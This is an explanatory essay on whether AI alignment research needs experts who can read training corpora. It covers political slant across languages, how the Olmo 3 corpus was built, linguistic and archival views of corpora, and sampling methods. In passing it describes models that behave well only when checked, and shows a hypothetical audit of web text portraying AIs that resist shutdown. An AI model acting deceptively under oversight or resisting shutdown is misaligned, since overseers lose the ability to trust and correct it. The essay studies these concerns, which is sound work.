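# Expertise in training corpora and expertise in models: does AI alignment lack people who can read its data?

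## Corpora, models and the people who study each

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large collection of text, called a corpus. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment researchers have mostly studied how models answer, how they respond to training, and what happens inside them. Corpus linguists, sociolinguists and archivists study collections of text, and have long asked what those collections record about the societies that made them. It is an open question whether alignment teams lack that knowledge, and whether lacking it does any harm.

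The study of corpora and the study of models meet in the question of why a model's answers about a government might change with the language of the prompt. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Readers who did not know which answer was which found the Chinese-prompted one more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time.

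The effect extends beyond China and beyond one ageing model. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from nine developers on 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote a case for, a case against and several neutral passages, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two cases. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in that position as the choice of model did, and democracy was the topic most sensitive to language. But systematic variation was a small part of the total, about 88% of which came from the wording of individual prompts.

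One way to answer the puzzle is to examine what happens inside the model. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as it processes a sentence, and researchers can break these lists down into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable idea. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together, and reserved some of the features for ideas that only one of the two models uses. Among Qwen's they found a feature that they labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something close to propaganda when they turned the feature up and a more truthful answer when they turned it down. The same adjustment did almost nothing in Llama.

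That experiment compares models rather than languages, but other work offers some evidence about languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a political direction derived from English text also shifts a model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that changing the language moves a model's position on a political compass but rarely reorders the ideologies on it, which suggests that the languages share one political map and each shifts it slightly. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reviews studies that found neurons whose activity differs systematically between languages, a plausible mechanism for these shifts.

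The other way is to examine the corpus. Waight and colleagues argue that Chinese-language training text carries the slant of state-scripted newspaper articles, and that models learn it from there. This is a data-level explanation, one that traces behaviour to particular texts, or properties of texts, in the training data. It is compatible with an explanation based on the model's internals. Jiralerspong and Bricken expressly make no claim about where their feature came from, and a list of newspaper articles does not show which part of a model carries their influence. But a developer who turns down a feature repairs only one model, and if the cause is in the text, the next model trained on that text may well need the same repair.

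Amayuelas and colleagues could predict each model's pattern fairly well from the average of the other ten (a correlation of 0.61), so the cause is probably something the models share. Training text and the translated prompts, which were the same for every model, are both obvious candidates. The researchers also found that the pattern followed known differences in cultural values no better than chance. Whether a pattern comes from the training data has to be shown case by case.

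### Making a pretraining corpus

Most training text begins as a copy of the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes snapshots of billions of pages. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) notes that well-known open training sets, including DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and the web portion of Dolma 3, derive from these snapshots. Developers of leading commercial models disclose little about what they do with this text. The Allen Institute for AI discloses nearly everything, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the institute built Dolma 3, the corpus behind its Olmo 3 models.

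The team started with 252.6 billion documents. A program first extracted the text of each page from the surrounding code. Rules then removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and pages that repeat themselves. For language identification, a small classifier guessed the language of each page, and the team kept only English. These steps left 38.8 billion documents. Other developers set a minimum confidence for the classifier's guess, and a page that switches between two languages, or uses a dialect that was rare in the classifier's training data, can fall below that minimum.

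Removing duplicates eliminated three quarters of those documents. The team first removed identical copies, then near-identical ones, keeping the most recently crawled copy, and finally long passages that recur across pages, such as standard headers and footers. That left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original collection.

The next step is quality filtering, where the word "quality" is misleading. A quality filter keeps or drops pages according to a score or a rule, and in Olmo 3 the score came from a classifier trained on good and bad examples. The good examples were questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and several sets of chatbot instructions and conversations. The bad examples were ordinary web text. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful explanation. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*,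 say that "quality" in their own experiments means only that a document triggers such a classifier, whatever a human reader might think of it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, list the definition of these filters as one of the ways developers' values enter a model, usually without anyone saying so.

Small choices in filtering can have large effects. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) noticed that a common rule against pages with too few letters, meant to catch garbled text, was discarding pages full of mathematical formulas. They dropped five of the usual rules, loosened three more and let mathematics, science and code pages skip this filtering stage. These changes kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, whereas the conventional rules would have kept 12.7 billion.

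The last step is mixing, or deciding how much of each kind of text to use. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different blends of topics, tested them, and fitted equations that predict test results from the blend. The blend with the best predicted results sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, the team also upsampled, including pages with high quality scores several times, up to a limit of seven. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages supplied 76% of them, academic PDFs 14%, code 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

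### From corpus to assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict this text. In doing so, the model picks up grammar, facts, styles and the opinions that go with them. Next comes midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as a way to improve targeted skills such as mathematics and reasoning. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. Other models had written or rewritten much of that text, including invented mathematics problems, worked reasoning and Reddit threads turned into multiple-choice questions.

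The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs in which one answer is better than the other, and finally practises on tasks where a program or another model scores the result. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows most of the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs, compared with billions of documents in pretraining.

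Much alignment work happens at this late stage or after it. Researchers choose the examples and rewards, test the finished model, try to provoke it into bad behaviour, and study its internal workings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this last kind of work, called mechanistic interpretability, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They argue that tests of behaviour alone can miss serious failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and that people design how a model learns without choosing what it learns. One of the survey's fifteen chapters covers training data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training documents a given output depends on. Somebody still has to work out whether each of those documents is an editorial, a parody or one of many copies of a press release.

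### Corpus linguists, sociolinguists and archivists

Corpus linguists study language by counting and comparing how people use it in collections of real text. In the 1960s Henry Kučera and W. Nelson Francis of Brown University assembled an early collection for computers, a million words of American English from 1961, in 500 samples that ranged from press reports to romantic fiction. The design reflects what corpus linguists are trained to notice. A word's frequency depends heavily on register, the type of text that a situation calls for, and means little without another collection to compare it with. The word's context also matters, because a word can be equally common in two collections and a model can still learn quite different meanings from each. Faced with Chinese political news, a corpus linguist would list every occurrence of the word for "democracy" with the words around it, and check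 whether it appears alongside elections and opposition parties or in official formulas such as "whole-process people's democracy".

Sociolinguists study how language varies with speaker, audience and setting, and what the variation conveys. In 1962 William Labov asked shop assistants in three New York department stores where to find something on the fourth floor, and listened for the *r* in their answer, "fourth floor". Staff in the most expensive store pronounced it far more often than staff in the cheapest. Sociolinguists learn to recognise such choices as signals of status, loyalty, distance or mockery, and written text is full of them too. Chinese internet users used to say that a deleted post had "been harmonised", to mock the official slogan of a harmonious society. A program that scores words for sentiment could easily count "harmonised" as praise.

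Archivists appraise records, meaning they decide which to keep and which to discard. They also preserve evidence of a record's provenance, which covers who created it, why, and who has held it since. They keep the papers of one office together, where possible in the order the office kept them, because a memo is easier to interpret beside the letter it answers. They also ask what is missing and who removed it. In the Chinese case, they would trace a reposted article to the newspaper and then to the office that issued the script, and they would ask which critical articles censors deleted before any crawler could copy them. Olmo 3's removal of near-duplicates is also a form of appraisal. It can discard the original of a text, and it discards the record of how widely the text had spread.

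### Two kinds of expertise and three claims

Corpus expertise is knowing who wrote the texts in a collection, for whom and under what conditions, and what the texts convey socially. Model expertise is knowing how models are built, trained, tested and examined internally. Many people have some of both.

Computational linguists, who write programs that process language, are the clearest case. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) complained in *What's In My Big Data?* that developers release huge corpora and describe how they made them, but don't document what is in them. They built tools to count and search the contents of ten such corpora. Yanai Elazar, the first author, also co-wrote the interpretability survey by Barez and colleagues. Data engineers learn about corpora on the job. When the Olmo team tried to remove personal information from its PDFs, it found that automatic detection worked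 only if it took the type of document into account. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a name and an employer, but the paper's author meant the public to read it. The engineers came to this question of audience without an archivist's help.

The claim that alignment lacks people who can read its data combines three claims. One is that properties of training text explain some of the behaviour that matters for alignment, as *Alignment Pretraining* argues for text about AI. Establishing this requires experiments that change the text and keep the rest of the training the same, or nearly the same, because resemblance between a text and a behaviour is not enough to show that one explains the other.

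The bank statements and the rescued mathematics pages are evidence against a strong version of the claim that corpus linguists, sociolinguists and archivists see things in the data that engineers miss. But engineers know mathematics well, and their benchmarks reward it. They might not have noticed an equally large loss of sermons or dialect poetry. People outside those three professions also have relevant knowledge. The researchers who traced Chinese state media into chatbots work mostly in sociology and political science.

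The remaining claim is that alignment teams do not employ people with expertise in training corpora. Researchers can test this by checking author lists, job advertisements and professional backgrounds. The claim could be true but matter little if engineers with good search tools find the same things. Hiring people to read the training text will also not help where the text does not explain a behaviour.

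## What linguists and archivists say a training corpus is

Developers usually describe a pretraining corpus by its size and source, as in "six trillion tokens, mostly from the web". Linguists treat a corpus as a sample of somebody's language, and archivists treat it as a collection that somebody selected. Either description is useful to an alignment team only if it leads to better predictions about the model than the developer's does.

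### A sample of a variety

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025), in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, ask what a language model is a model of. The ten linguists, all at the University of Birmingham, begin with the concept of a variety, which they define as a population of texts that share some external circumstance. The social background of the people who produce the texts defines a dialect, the situation defines a register, and the span of time defines a period. "Scottish novels written by women in the twentieth century" specifies all three. A conversation counts as a text, and varieties can be as broad as English or as narrow as one politician's speeches.

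On this view, a corpus is a sample from such a population. How well it represents the population depends on its size and on whether the collector knew which smaller varieties to include. A handful of emails and transcripts from Great Britain represents British English, but badly. A language model learns from a corpus to predict words, and every corpus samples some variety, so every model is a model of some variety, even if nobody has worked out which. Grieve and colleagues add that many problems with language models come from a mismatch between the variety the developers wanted and the variety they sampled.

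Only the claim about mismatch could turn out to be false, because the linguists define a corpus's variety as the smallest one that covers all its texts. By that definition, even a corpus of tax forms and love poems has a variety. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, the cognitive scientist Trott gives the more useful example of an imaginary corpus made up of 60% Wikipedia, 20% news since 1987 and 20% social media posts. Changing the proportions would change the mix of varieties it represents. It would take experiments to find out whether and how the resulting model would also behave differently.

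### Two sentences about nappies

"I left the diapers in the trunk" and "I left the nappies in the boot" report the same fact, but the first speaker is probably American and the second British. Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve (2021), in *On learning and representing social meaning in NLP*, call the shared fact the referential meaning and the information about the speaker the social meaning. (NLP, natural language processing, is the engineering of programs that handle language.) Social meaning can also reflect differences within a small community. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, William Labov found that fishermen who opposed the growth of tourism pronounced the vowels in "right" and "house" differently from islanders who felt closer to the mainland. Spelling can carry social meaning too. "How are you doin?" and "How are you doinggg?" are the same question in different styles,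 and a program that corrects the spelling before analysing the text removes that difference.

A little arithmetic shows how a model could pick up social meaning from text alone. Suppose that 90% of the sentences in a corpus are American and 10% British, and that "nappies" is 50 times as common in the British ones. Before any word appears, the odds that a sentence is British are 1 to 9. After "nappies" they are 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. A model that had learned this corpus perfectly would now expect the boot to belong to a car, and the car to be in a car park and not a parking lot. Its probability for the next word x after a context c would be a weighted average over the varieties v in the corpus:

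P(x | c) = Σ P(v | c) × P(x | c, v), where P(v | c) is proportional to (share of v in the corpus) × P(c | v)

Real models only approximate this ideal, but it shows when the make-up of a corpus should matter. A variety's share of the corpus has the most influence when the prompt doesn't indicate which variety to use. When the prompt makes the variety obvious, the share matters mainly because the model needs enough examples of that variety to learn it.

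### Bias, adaptation, change and scale

Grieve and colleagues apply their claim about mismatch to five problems: social bias, domain adaptation, language change, scale and alignment.

The linguists describe two forms of social bias. A model may serve some people worse because their dialect was rare in training, as when a model trained only on American English misinterprets "boot" or "underground". This problem comes directly from the corpus. A model may also repeat insulting stereotypes. The linguists suggest that this happens partly because the people insulted seldom get to portray themselves in the training text, and that more of their own writing would help. That is less certain, because the added writing leaves the insults in the corpus, and a prompt in the style of an insult could still bring them out. But the linguists have a good reason for wanting to act during pretraining, since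 developers who remove toxic language from a finished model tend to end up with one that produces less text about the insulted group altogether.

Domain adaptation means preparing a general model for a narrower job, often by continuing its pretraining on text from that job, such as customer service transcripts. In sociolinguistic terms, the developer moves the model from a broad variety of language to a narrow one, which is easier to predict because it varies less. This suggests that a developer who has no Scottish telephone conversations could combine other Scottish text with telephone conversations from elsewhere. Research on hate speech detection offers some support for this sociolinguistic view, since programs adapted to a particular dialect or register performed better.

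Because languages change, developers have to keep collecting text, and more and more of it will come from other models. Many engineers want to keep such text out, but Grieve and colleagues regard it as another register that a model of present-day language has to include. They also point out that models deteriorate when trained on other models' output. These positions are compatible only if developers know which texts a machine wrote and can limit their share. Trott would include machine-written text only if it is labelled. The linguists doubt that anyone can reliably identify text that people and machines write together, so the two positions still conflict.

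The linguists hypothesize that more data improves a model only as long as it also adds sociolinguistic diversity. The evidence for this is thin. They cite OpenAI's GPT-3, which outperformed GPT-J, an open model of similar design whose corpus they presume was less carefully curated. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and GPT-J has six billion. GPT-J did about as well as a version of GPT-3 close to its own size. The linguists also observe that training a model twice on half its data doesn't make up for losing the other half. This shows that new text helps, but new text brings new facts and phrases even when it comes from a familiar variety of language. A proper test would hold the amount of text constant and change the number of varieties in it.

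### What Grieve and colleagues mean by alignment

Grieve and colleagues use "alignment" to mean guiding AI systems to behave in accordance with the values and expectations of society. They imagine a program that writes reviews of scientific literature. An obviously misaligned program writes nonsense, a less obviously misaligned one invents references, and the most insidious writes accurate, fluent reviews that leave out certain researchers or ideas. Alignment researchers would recognise all of these as failures, but much of their work concerns a case Grieve and colleagues don't include, in which the program writes fair reviews when it expects somebody to check them and slanted reviews when it does not.

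The two groups also differ about whose wishes count. A model that faithfully serves a dishonest developer is aligned with its developer but not with society. The linguists note that alignment involves deciding where to guide AI systems as well as how. Both problems are real, but the linguists' proposal is mostly about where to guide the systems, while research on deceptive models is mostly about how to keep models following that guidance.

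The proposal assumes that a society's values show in how its members use language. A corpus that covers all the society's dialects and registers in fair proportion would therefore contain its values in fair proportion too. A model trained on that corpus would reflect those values without anyone having to write them down first. The linguists call the failure to do this "varietal misalignment". They consider it a major source of misalignment in general, and suggest that a more diverse corpus could make models less prone to dishonest behaviour.

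This argument has two problems. First, what people write about is a poor guide to what they approve of. Crime fiction, for example, contains far more murder than its readers would tolerate. Second, before post-training, a model that has learned many voices continues in whichever one the prompt suggests, as in the nappies example, rather than averaging them into a public conscience. In post-training, its developers train it to answer in an assistant's voice that they choose.

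Grieve and colleagues concede that a model trained on a perfectly balanced English corpus could still produce racist text, because some English text is racist. Their remedy is to give extra weight to groups that have suffered disadvantage, or whose outlook society wants to encourage. Someone must then decide which outlooks those are, so the proposal loses its main attraction, which was that nobody had to specify the values.

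The proposal is most convincing as an account of whose language a model handles well and whose views it can express. The linguists hope it will also help with deception and unintended goals, but they offer no experiment to show this. The corpus may still affect such behaviour if *Alignment Pretraining* is right about text on AI. The linguists associate registers with topics as well as settings, so stories about treacherous machines could count as a variety. But balanced sampling would not reveal a problem with these stories, because they would be a small genre in its proper proportion. A corpus could therefore represent a society faithfully and still teach a model something undesirable about how machines act.

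### The corpus as an archive

Archivists look at who selected a collection and why. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) compare archivists' methods with those of machine learning, where researchers mostly take whatever text is available, a practice they call laissez-faire collection. An archive instead starts with a mission statement that defines what it collects. Jo and Gebru draw lessons about inclusivity, consent, power, transparency and ethics, with working examples of each. One is Mukurtu, a system in which indigenous communities label their own records and decide who may see them. Some professional associations can revoke the membership of an archivist who breaks their code of conduct.

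The archival lesson most relevant to training corpora is about appraisal. At the Hoover archives at Stanford, committees set the mission and then a policy on what to collect and where to look. Professional curators judge whether a collection fits the mission, how rare and authentic it is, and what value it will have for future generations. Finally, staff go through the folders and may discard private or irrelevant items. In rigorous appraisal, archivists also write down the reasons for their decisions.

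Jo and Gebru try this out on WebText, the corpus OpenAI built for its GPT-2 model in 2019. It consists of 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. WebText never had a mission statement, so they write one, which shows that the corpus is for research on language models and that its makers selected very little. They then design a second collection to add the everyday American English of people who rarely write online, which WebText lacks. It would draw on oral histories, interviews and existing community archives. They admit that such work is expensive and that selective collecting gives power to the people who select.

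Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, treat the pretraining corpus as an informal archive. Such corpora outlive their original purpose. Academic researchers assembled BookCorpus to train a model that compares sentences, and Google later used it to train BERT, an influential language model. Corpora also preserve text. The widely copied C4 corpus comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019, so it may hold the last copy of pages their owners have since deleted.

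Filtering is then a form of appraisal that programs carry out billions of times. Archivists ask whether future readers will want a record, while the makers of a corpus mainly ask whether a page will improve the model's test scores. WebText's makers removed Wikipedia because common tests draw on it, but an archivist would be unlikely to discard an encyclopedia for that reason. Corpus makers also differ in how they treat offensive language. The makers of The Pile, GPT-J's corpus, mostly documented it and left it in. C4's makers dropped every page that contained any word on a list, which removed some dialects more often than others.

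Desai and colleagues say that these corpora are not archives in the traditional sense. A page that a filter rejects is still on the web, whereas an archive may destroy what it rejects. A visitor to an archive can also examine a letter and the folder it came from, while a chatbot user gets a sentence with no source document to examine. The comparison is still useful because most descriptions of corpora leave out the reasons for filtering rules, even when developers publish the rules themselves. Knowing the reason for a rule often helps in guessing what else it removed.

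### The provenance of one web page

Archivists have replied that these lessons leave out provenance, the principle on which their profession rests. Jo and Gebru mention it only in passing, as something to check during appraisal. In recent decades archivists have broadened the concept from a record's creator and keepers to include the society around them. The archival scholar Tom Nesmith gives the example of a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Its provenance includes Steinbruck and his employer, the North West Company. It also includes the Aboriginal practice of writing on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that kept the journal, and the editors who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

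AI researchers often use the word more narrowly, for a chain that leads from a dataset back to whoever holds the rights. This helps a developer decide whether it may use a text, but reveals little about what the text is. Archivists also doubt that a standard form is enough to describe a record, because description requires interpretation by trained people. Pitt SCI's *New Open-Access Article* (2026), a notice from the University of Pittsburgh, reports Frances Corry's argument that archival ideas already shape how AI researchers document datasets, and that archives could now learn from that documentation.

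Full provenance would have to show who wrote a text and where it was copied. For example, a local newspaper's website might run an article about a factory that has cut its emissions, when the factory's press office wrote most of it and a dozen other sites reposted it.

| Question | What a typical corpus keeps | What an archivist would want to add |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The web address, perhaps a byline | The press office wrote it and an editor shortened it |
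| Why? | Nothing | The factory was applying for a permit, and the newspaper was short of staff |
| What belongs with it? | Usually nothing, once a program has extracted the text | The critical report it answered, the readers' comments, a later correction |
| Who has handled it? | The date of the crawl | The sites that reposted it, and which copy survived the removal of duplicates |
| What is missing? | Nothing | Comments that moderators deleted, and critical sites that block crawlers |

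Thirteen sites appear to agree that the factory is clean, but they all rely on one source with a stake in the claim. If several copies survive in the corpus, the model may repeat the factory's claim with more confidence than the evidence supports. A researcher who knows only the article's topic and quality score has no reason to expect this.

Nobody could describe every page in a training corpus. At one minute each, the 9.7 billion documents left in Olmo 3's corpus after deduplication would take about 80,000 years of full-time work. Archivists usually describe one creator's records as a group rather than sheet by sheet, and a developer could do the same for each publisher or website, starting with the largest. This is easier if the corpus keeps each page's web address, because deduplication and sorting by topic both scatter pages from the same source.

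### Can a corpus represent a society?

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026), who mostly work in the humanities, share the archivists' complaint. In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, they object that developers treat training text as a uniform raw material, like oil, and value it for its effect on performance. They would like a corpus of books, for example, to record each book's date, genre and provenance, and perhaps something about its author.

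They disagree with Grieve and colleagues about the remedy. They argue that AI can never be representative, and that developers should stop pursuing a representative dataset and instead describe the perspective of the one they have. They draw on the work of historians of slavery. The surviving archives are so damaged and one-sided that no reweighting can recover what enslaved people would have written. One of the group, the historian Jessica Marie Johnson, borrows the database term "null value" to mark the places of people whose stories nobody can recover. The group also warns against filling such gaps with invented text.

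The disagreement is smaller for narrow varieties. To sample a variety well, a developer has to define it, know its parts and obtain the texts. That is feasible for the newspapers of one country in one decade. Klein and colleagues themselves welcome a project by the literary scholar Ted Underwood and collaborators to train a model only on nineteenth-century English writing, which is very close to modelling a chosen variety.

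For a whole society, all three requirements become hard to meet. Most language is talk that nobody recorded. It is also unclear what a "representative" corpus should represent, as Trott points out. A news agency report written once and read by a million people could count once or a million times. Grieve and colleagues want to include dialects according to their size and distinctiveness, but these criteria conflict when a small dialect is very distinctive. Their proposal for alignment depends on representing society as a whole, and on that point Klein and colleagues have the stronger argument. But Klein and colleagues' advice is incomplete, because a developer who has carefully described the perspective of a corpus still has to decide how much of each kind of text to train on.

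### Do wrong descriptions lead to wrong predictions?

OpenAI's researchers had filtered non-English pages out of WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, so they were surprised that the model could translate French into English, although badly. They then ran a program that identifies languages and found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text. The French text explained the behaviour, but the researchers needed only a standard tool, not a linguist, to find it.

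OpenAI built WebText from pages that Reddit users linked to, many of which came from newspapers, blogs and GitHub, a site for sharing code. People often call it Reddit data, which suggests that GPT-2 should write like a member of a Reddit forum, but Reddit users chose the texts and other people wrote them. Jo and Gebru note that a 2013 survey found American Reddit users to be disproportionately young, male and urban, and infer that the corpus covers topics that interest such people. Someone who knew all this, and not just the size of the corpus and the name of its source, would predict that GPT-2 writes like journalists and bloggers about things that young men in cities like to discuss.

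Some sociolinguists would object to treating language as a population of texts, because they see it as something people do together, with social meaning arising as they do it. Nguyen and colleagues describe experiments by Kathryn Campbell-Kibler in which listeners heard speakers say either "coming" or "comin". A speaker presented as a professor sounded knowledgeable saying "coming", while the same speaker presented as an experienced professional sounded knowledgeable saying "comin". The difference came from what listeners believed about the speaker, which a transcript would not contain. Jack Grieve also co-wrote this work, which concludes that linguistic context alone is not enough for learning social meaning. The archival scholar Michelle Caswell has made a similar case against treating archives as data.

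This objection further weakens the hope that a balanced corpus would capture a society's values. It weakens the claim that a model reflects its corpus less, because the model also has only the text during pretraining. Corpus experts who know how much a phrase's meaning depends on who says it to whom can even guess where a model that learned from text alone will misjudge it.

Engineers have a different reason for doubt. They expect a large enough model with enough data to learn even rare varieties, and a clear prompt can then make up for a variety's small share of the corpus. GPT-2 supports this view, since it gained some skill in French even though French made up only one part in 4,000 of its corpus. Post-training also changes much of what a model learned from the corpus, and Grieve and colleagues explicitly limit their argument to pretraining and its continuation.

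But engineers do act as if composition matters. The Olmo team searched for the best blend of pages, sorting them by topic and quality score, where a sociolinguist would sort them by dialect and register, so the practical dispute is over which categories best predict a model's behaviour. Researchers who trained similar models on one register at a time found that their test scores differed. Post-training is also most reliable in situations that its examples and rewards cover, and it did not remove the pro-government slant of GPT-3.5's Chinese answers. If the training text caused that slant, someone who knows that the corpus is "Chinese, with many reposts of state-scripted news", and not just "Chinese", should expect the slant to be strongest on subjects that the scripts covered and weaker on subjects that the state left alone.

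## Methods for reading a corpus too large to read

You can know what kind of collection a corpus is without knowing what it contains. Corpus linguists have spent decades learning about large collections from word counts and small samples. One question that matters for alignment is how a web corpus portrays AI systems when somebody tells them to shut down. This example can show how the linguists' methods work and what they add to the checks that engineers already run.

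The first step is to find the relevant pages, which engineers are well equipped to do. Elazar and colleagues built tools that index each corpus and return every document that contains a chosen combination of words. A researcher could search for pages that contain "AI", "robot" or "computer" together with "shut down", "switch off" or "unplug".

This search will also return news about a company that shut down its AI division, and it will miss a story in which the crew puts the ship's computer to sleep. *Alignment Pretraining* used a blocklist to build a corpus with as little text about AI as possible. The list covered general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. A list that broad suits a filter, because a wrongly flagged page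 is easy to replace. An audit needs a narrower search and an estimate of what the search misses. To get that estimate, a researcher can read a random sample of pages about AI in general, pick out those that describe a shutdown, and check how many the search found.

### Sorting pages by register

The search results will mix laboratory reports with film reviews and song lyrics. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, use a scheme of nine main registers and 16 subregisters that can separate many of these texts.

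| Main register | Subregisters | A page about AI shutdown that might belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | News report, sports report, narrative blog | A report on a laboratory test |
| Informational description | Encyclopedia article, research article, description of a thing or person, FAQ, legal terms | An encyclopedia entry on HAL 9000 |
| Opinion | Review, opinion blog, advice, religious blog or sermon | A film review |
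| Informational persuasion | Description with intent to sell, editorial or news and opinion blog | An advertisement for software that monitors AI agents |
| Interactive discussion | None | A forum thread about pulling the plug |
| How-to or instructions | Recipe | Steps for switching off a phone's assistant |
| Spoken | Interview | An interview with a robotics engineer |
| Lyrical | None | A song about a robot's last day |
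| Machine-translated | None | Any of these, after automatic translation |

The team assembled 72,504 manually labelled web pages in 16 languages and trained a multilingual language model on the five languages with the most pages. In most experiments, the classifier used only the first 512 tokens of a page. It gives each of the 25 labels a score between 0 and 1, and the page receives every label whose score passes a threshold, so it can have several labels or none. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) applied this classifier to an entire web corpus. At a threshold of 0.4, 27.1% of the English data was labelled as informational description, 6.5% as interactive discussion and 1.8% as instructions.

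Pages that combine registers, known as hybrids, are the main difficulty, and up to a quarter of web pages are hybrids. One Swedish food blog, for example, opens with a berry-picking trip and ends with a recipe for scrambled eggs. Henriksson and colleagues scored classifiers by F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of right labels that the classifier finds. A classifier trained only on hybrids scored 82% on other hybrids, about as well as a classifier for single-register pages scored on those pages. But the single-register classifier scored only 55% on hybrids, so the hard part is telling which pages are hybrids.

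Across all pages the score was about 77%, and larger models did no better. It rose to about 90% when the team set aside the 24% of pages with uncertain labels. The researchers conclude that many web pages have no clear register. That is plausible, but the rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team found the uncertain labels by checking where a classifier's predictions strongly conflicted with them. Better evidence is that at least three out of four labellers agreed on only 69% of the English texts.

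For the shutdown question, the scheme has two gaps. The classifier uses only the opening of a document, so it would miss ten pages of policy argument in an essay that begins with a scene from a film. The scheme also has no label for fiction among its 25. A short story is probably labelled as a narrative with no subregister, along with other narratives that fit none, so researchers have to find fiction another way, such as by the web addresses of sites that publish stories.

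Engineers' usual quality filters and topic labels don't reliably separate a news report on a disobedient machine from a joke about one. But some engineering work already sorts text by register, or type of text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) chose training text for small models by register. They used a less thoroughly cleaned version of the HPLT corpus because the usual cleaning might remove some registers more than others.

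### Drawing a sample

Suppose that a researcher draws 400 of the search results at random, and that 20 of them, or 5%, portray an AI that resists shutdown. For a share p in a sample of n documents, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the estimate is 5%, plus or minus 2.1 points, or about 3% to 7%. The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a sample of 400 documents is as accurate for a billion pages as for a million. Halving the error takes four times as many documents. Small samples are weak evidence that something is absent. If no machine in the 400 documents pleads for its life, up to about 0.75% of the search results, or 7,500 pages in a million, could still contain one that does.

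A simple random sample also wastes effort on common kinds of text. If fiction makes up 5% of the results, only about 20 of the 400 documents will be stories, and the error for fiction alone could be 22 points either way. The remedy is to divide the results into groups, called strata, by source and register, and to draw a separate sample from each. The figures in this example are invented:

| Stratum | Share of results | Documents read | AI resists | Rate | Contribution to the total |
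|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and reference pages | 70% | 200 | 4 | 2% | 1.4 points |
| Forum discussions | 25% | 100 | 4 | 4% | 1.0 point |
| Fiction sites | 5% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 2.6 points |
| All results | 100% | 400 | 60 | | 5.0% |

The machine resists in 60 of the 400 documents, or 15%, but that figure is high only because the researcher deliberately read a lot of fiction. Weighting each stratum by its share of the results brings the estimate back to 5%. The margin of error is now 1.96 × √(Σ W²p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.7 points, where W is a stratum's share. Fiction supplies one page in 20 but just over half of the resistance.

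Engineers' counts usually cover a whole corpus, so they have no sampling error. But a program can count only what someone has set it up to recognise. A person reading a sample can estimate how common something is even when recognising it takes judgement. The estimate's margin of error accounts only for chance in which documents were sampled. It doesn't account for pages that the search missed or the reader misunderstood, and it is too narrow if many of the documents copy one another.

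### Keyness

Readers who sort documents into "resists" and "complies" may overlook a pattern that fits neither. Keyness helps with this, because it picks out unusually frequent words without anyone deciding beforehand which words to look for. It compares a target corpus, here the pages about AI shutdown, with a reference corpus. The usual measure is log-likelihood, or G²:

G² = 2 × Σ O ln(O/E)

O is the number of times a word occurs in each corpus, and E is the number expected if the word were equally common in both. In an invented example, "refuses" occurs 120 times in a target corpus of 1 million words and 300 times in a reference corpus of 10 million. That makes 420 occurrences in 11 million words, so E is 38.2 for the target corpus and 381.8 for the reference corpus.

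G² = 2 × [120 × ln(120/38.2) + 300 × ln(300/381.8)] = 2 × [137.4 − 72.3] ≈ 130

The full formula has two more terms, for all the other words in each corpus, but here they add less than 0.01. If words occurred independently and at random, G² would exceed 10.8 once in a thousand tries.

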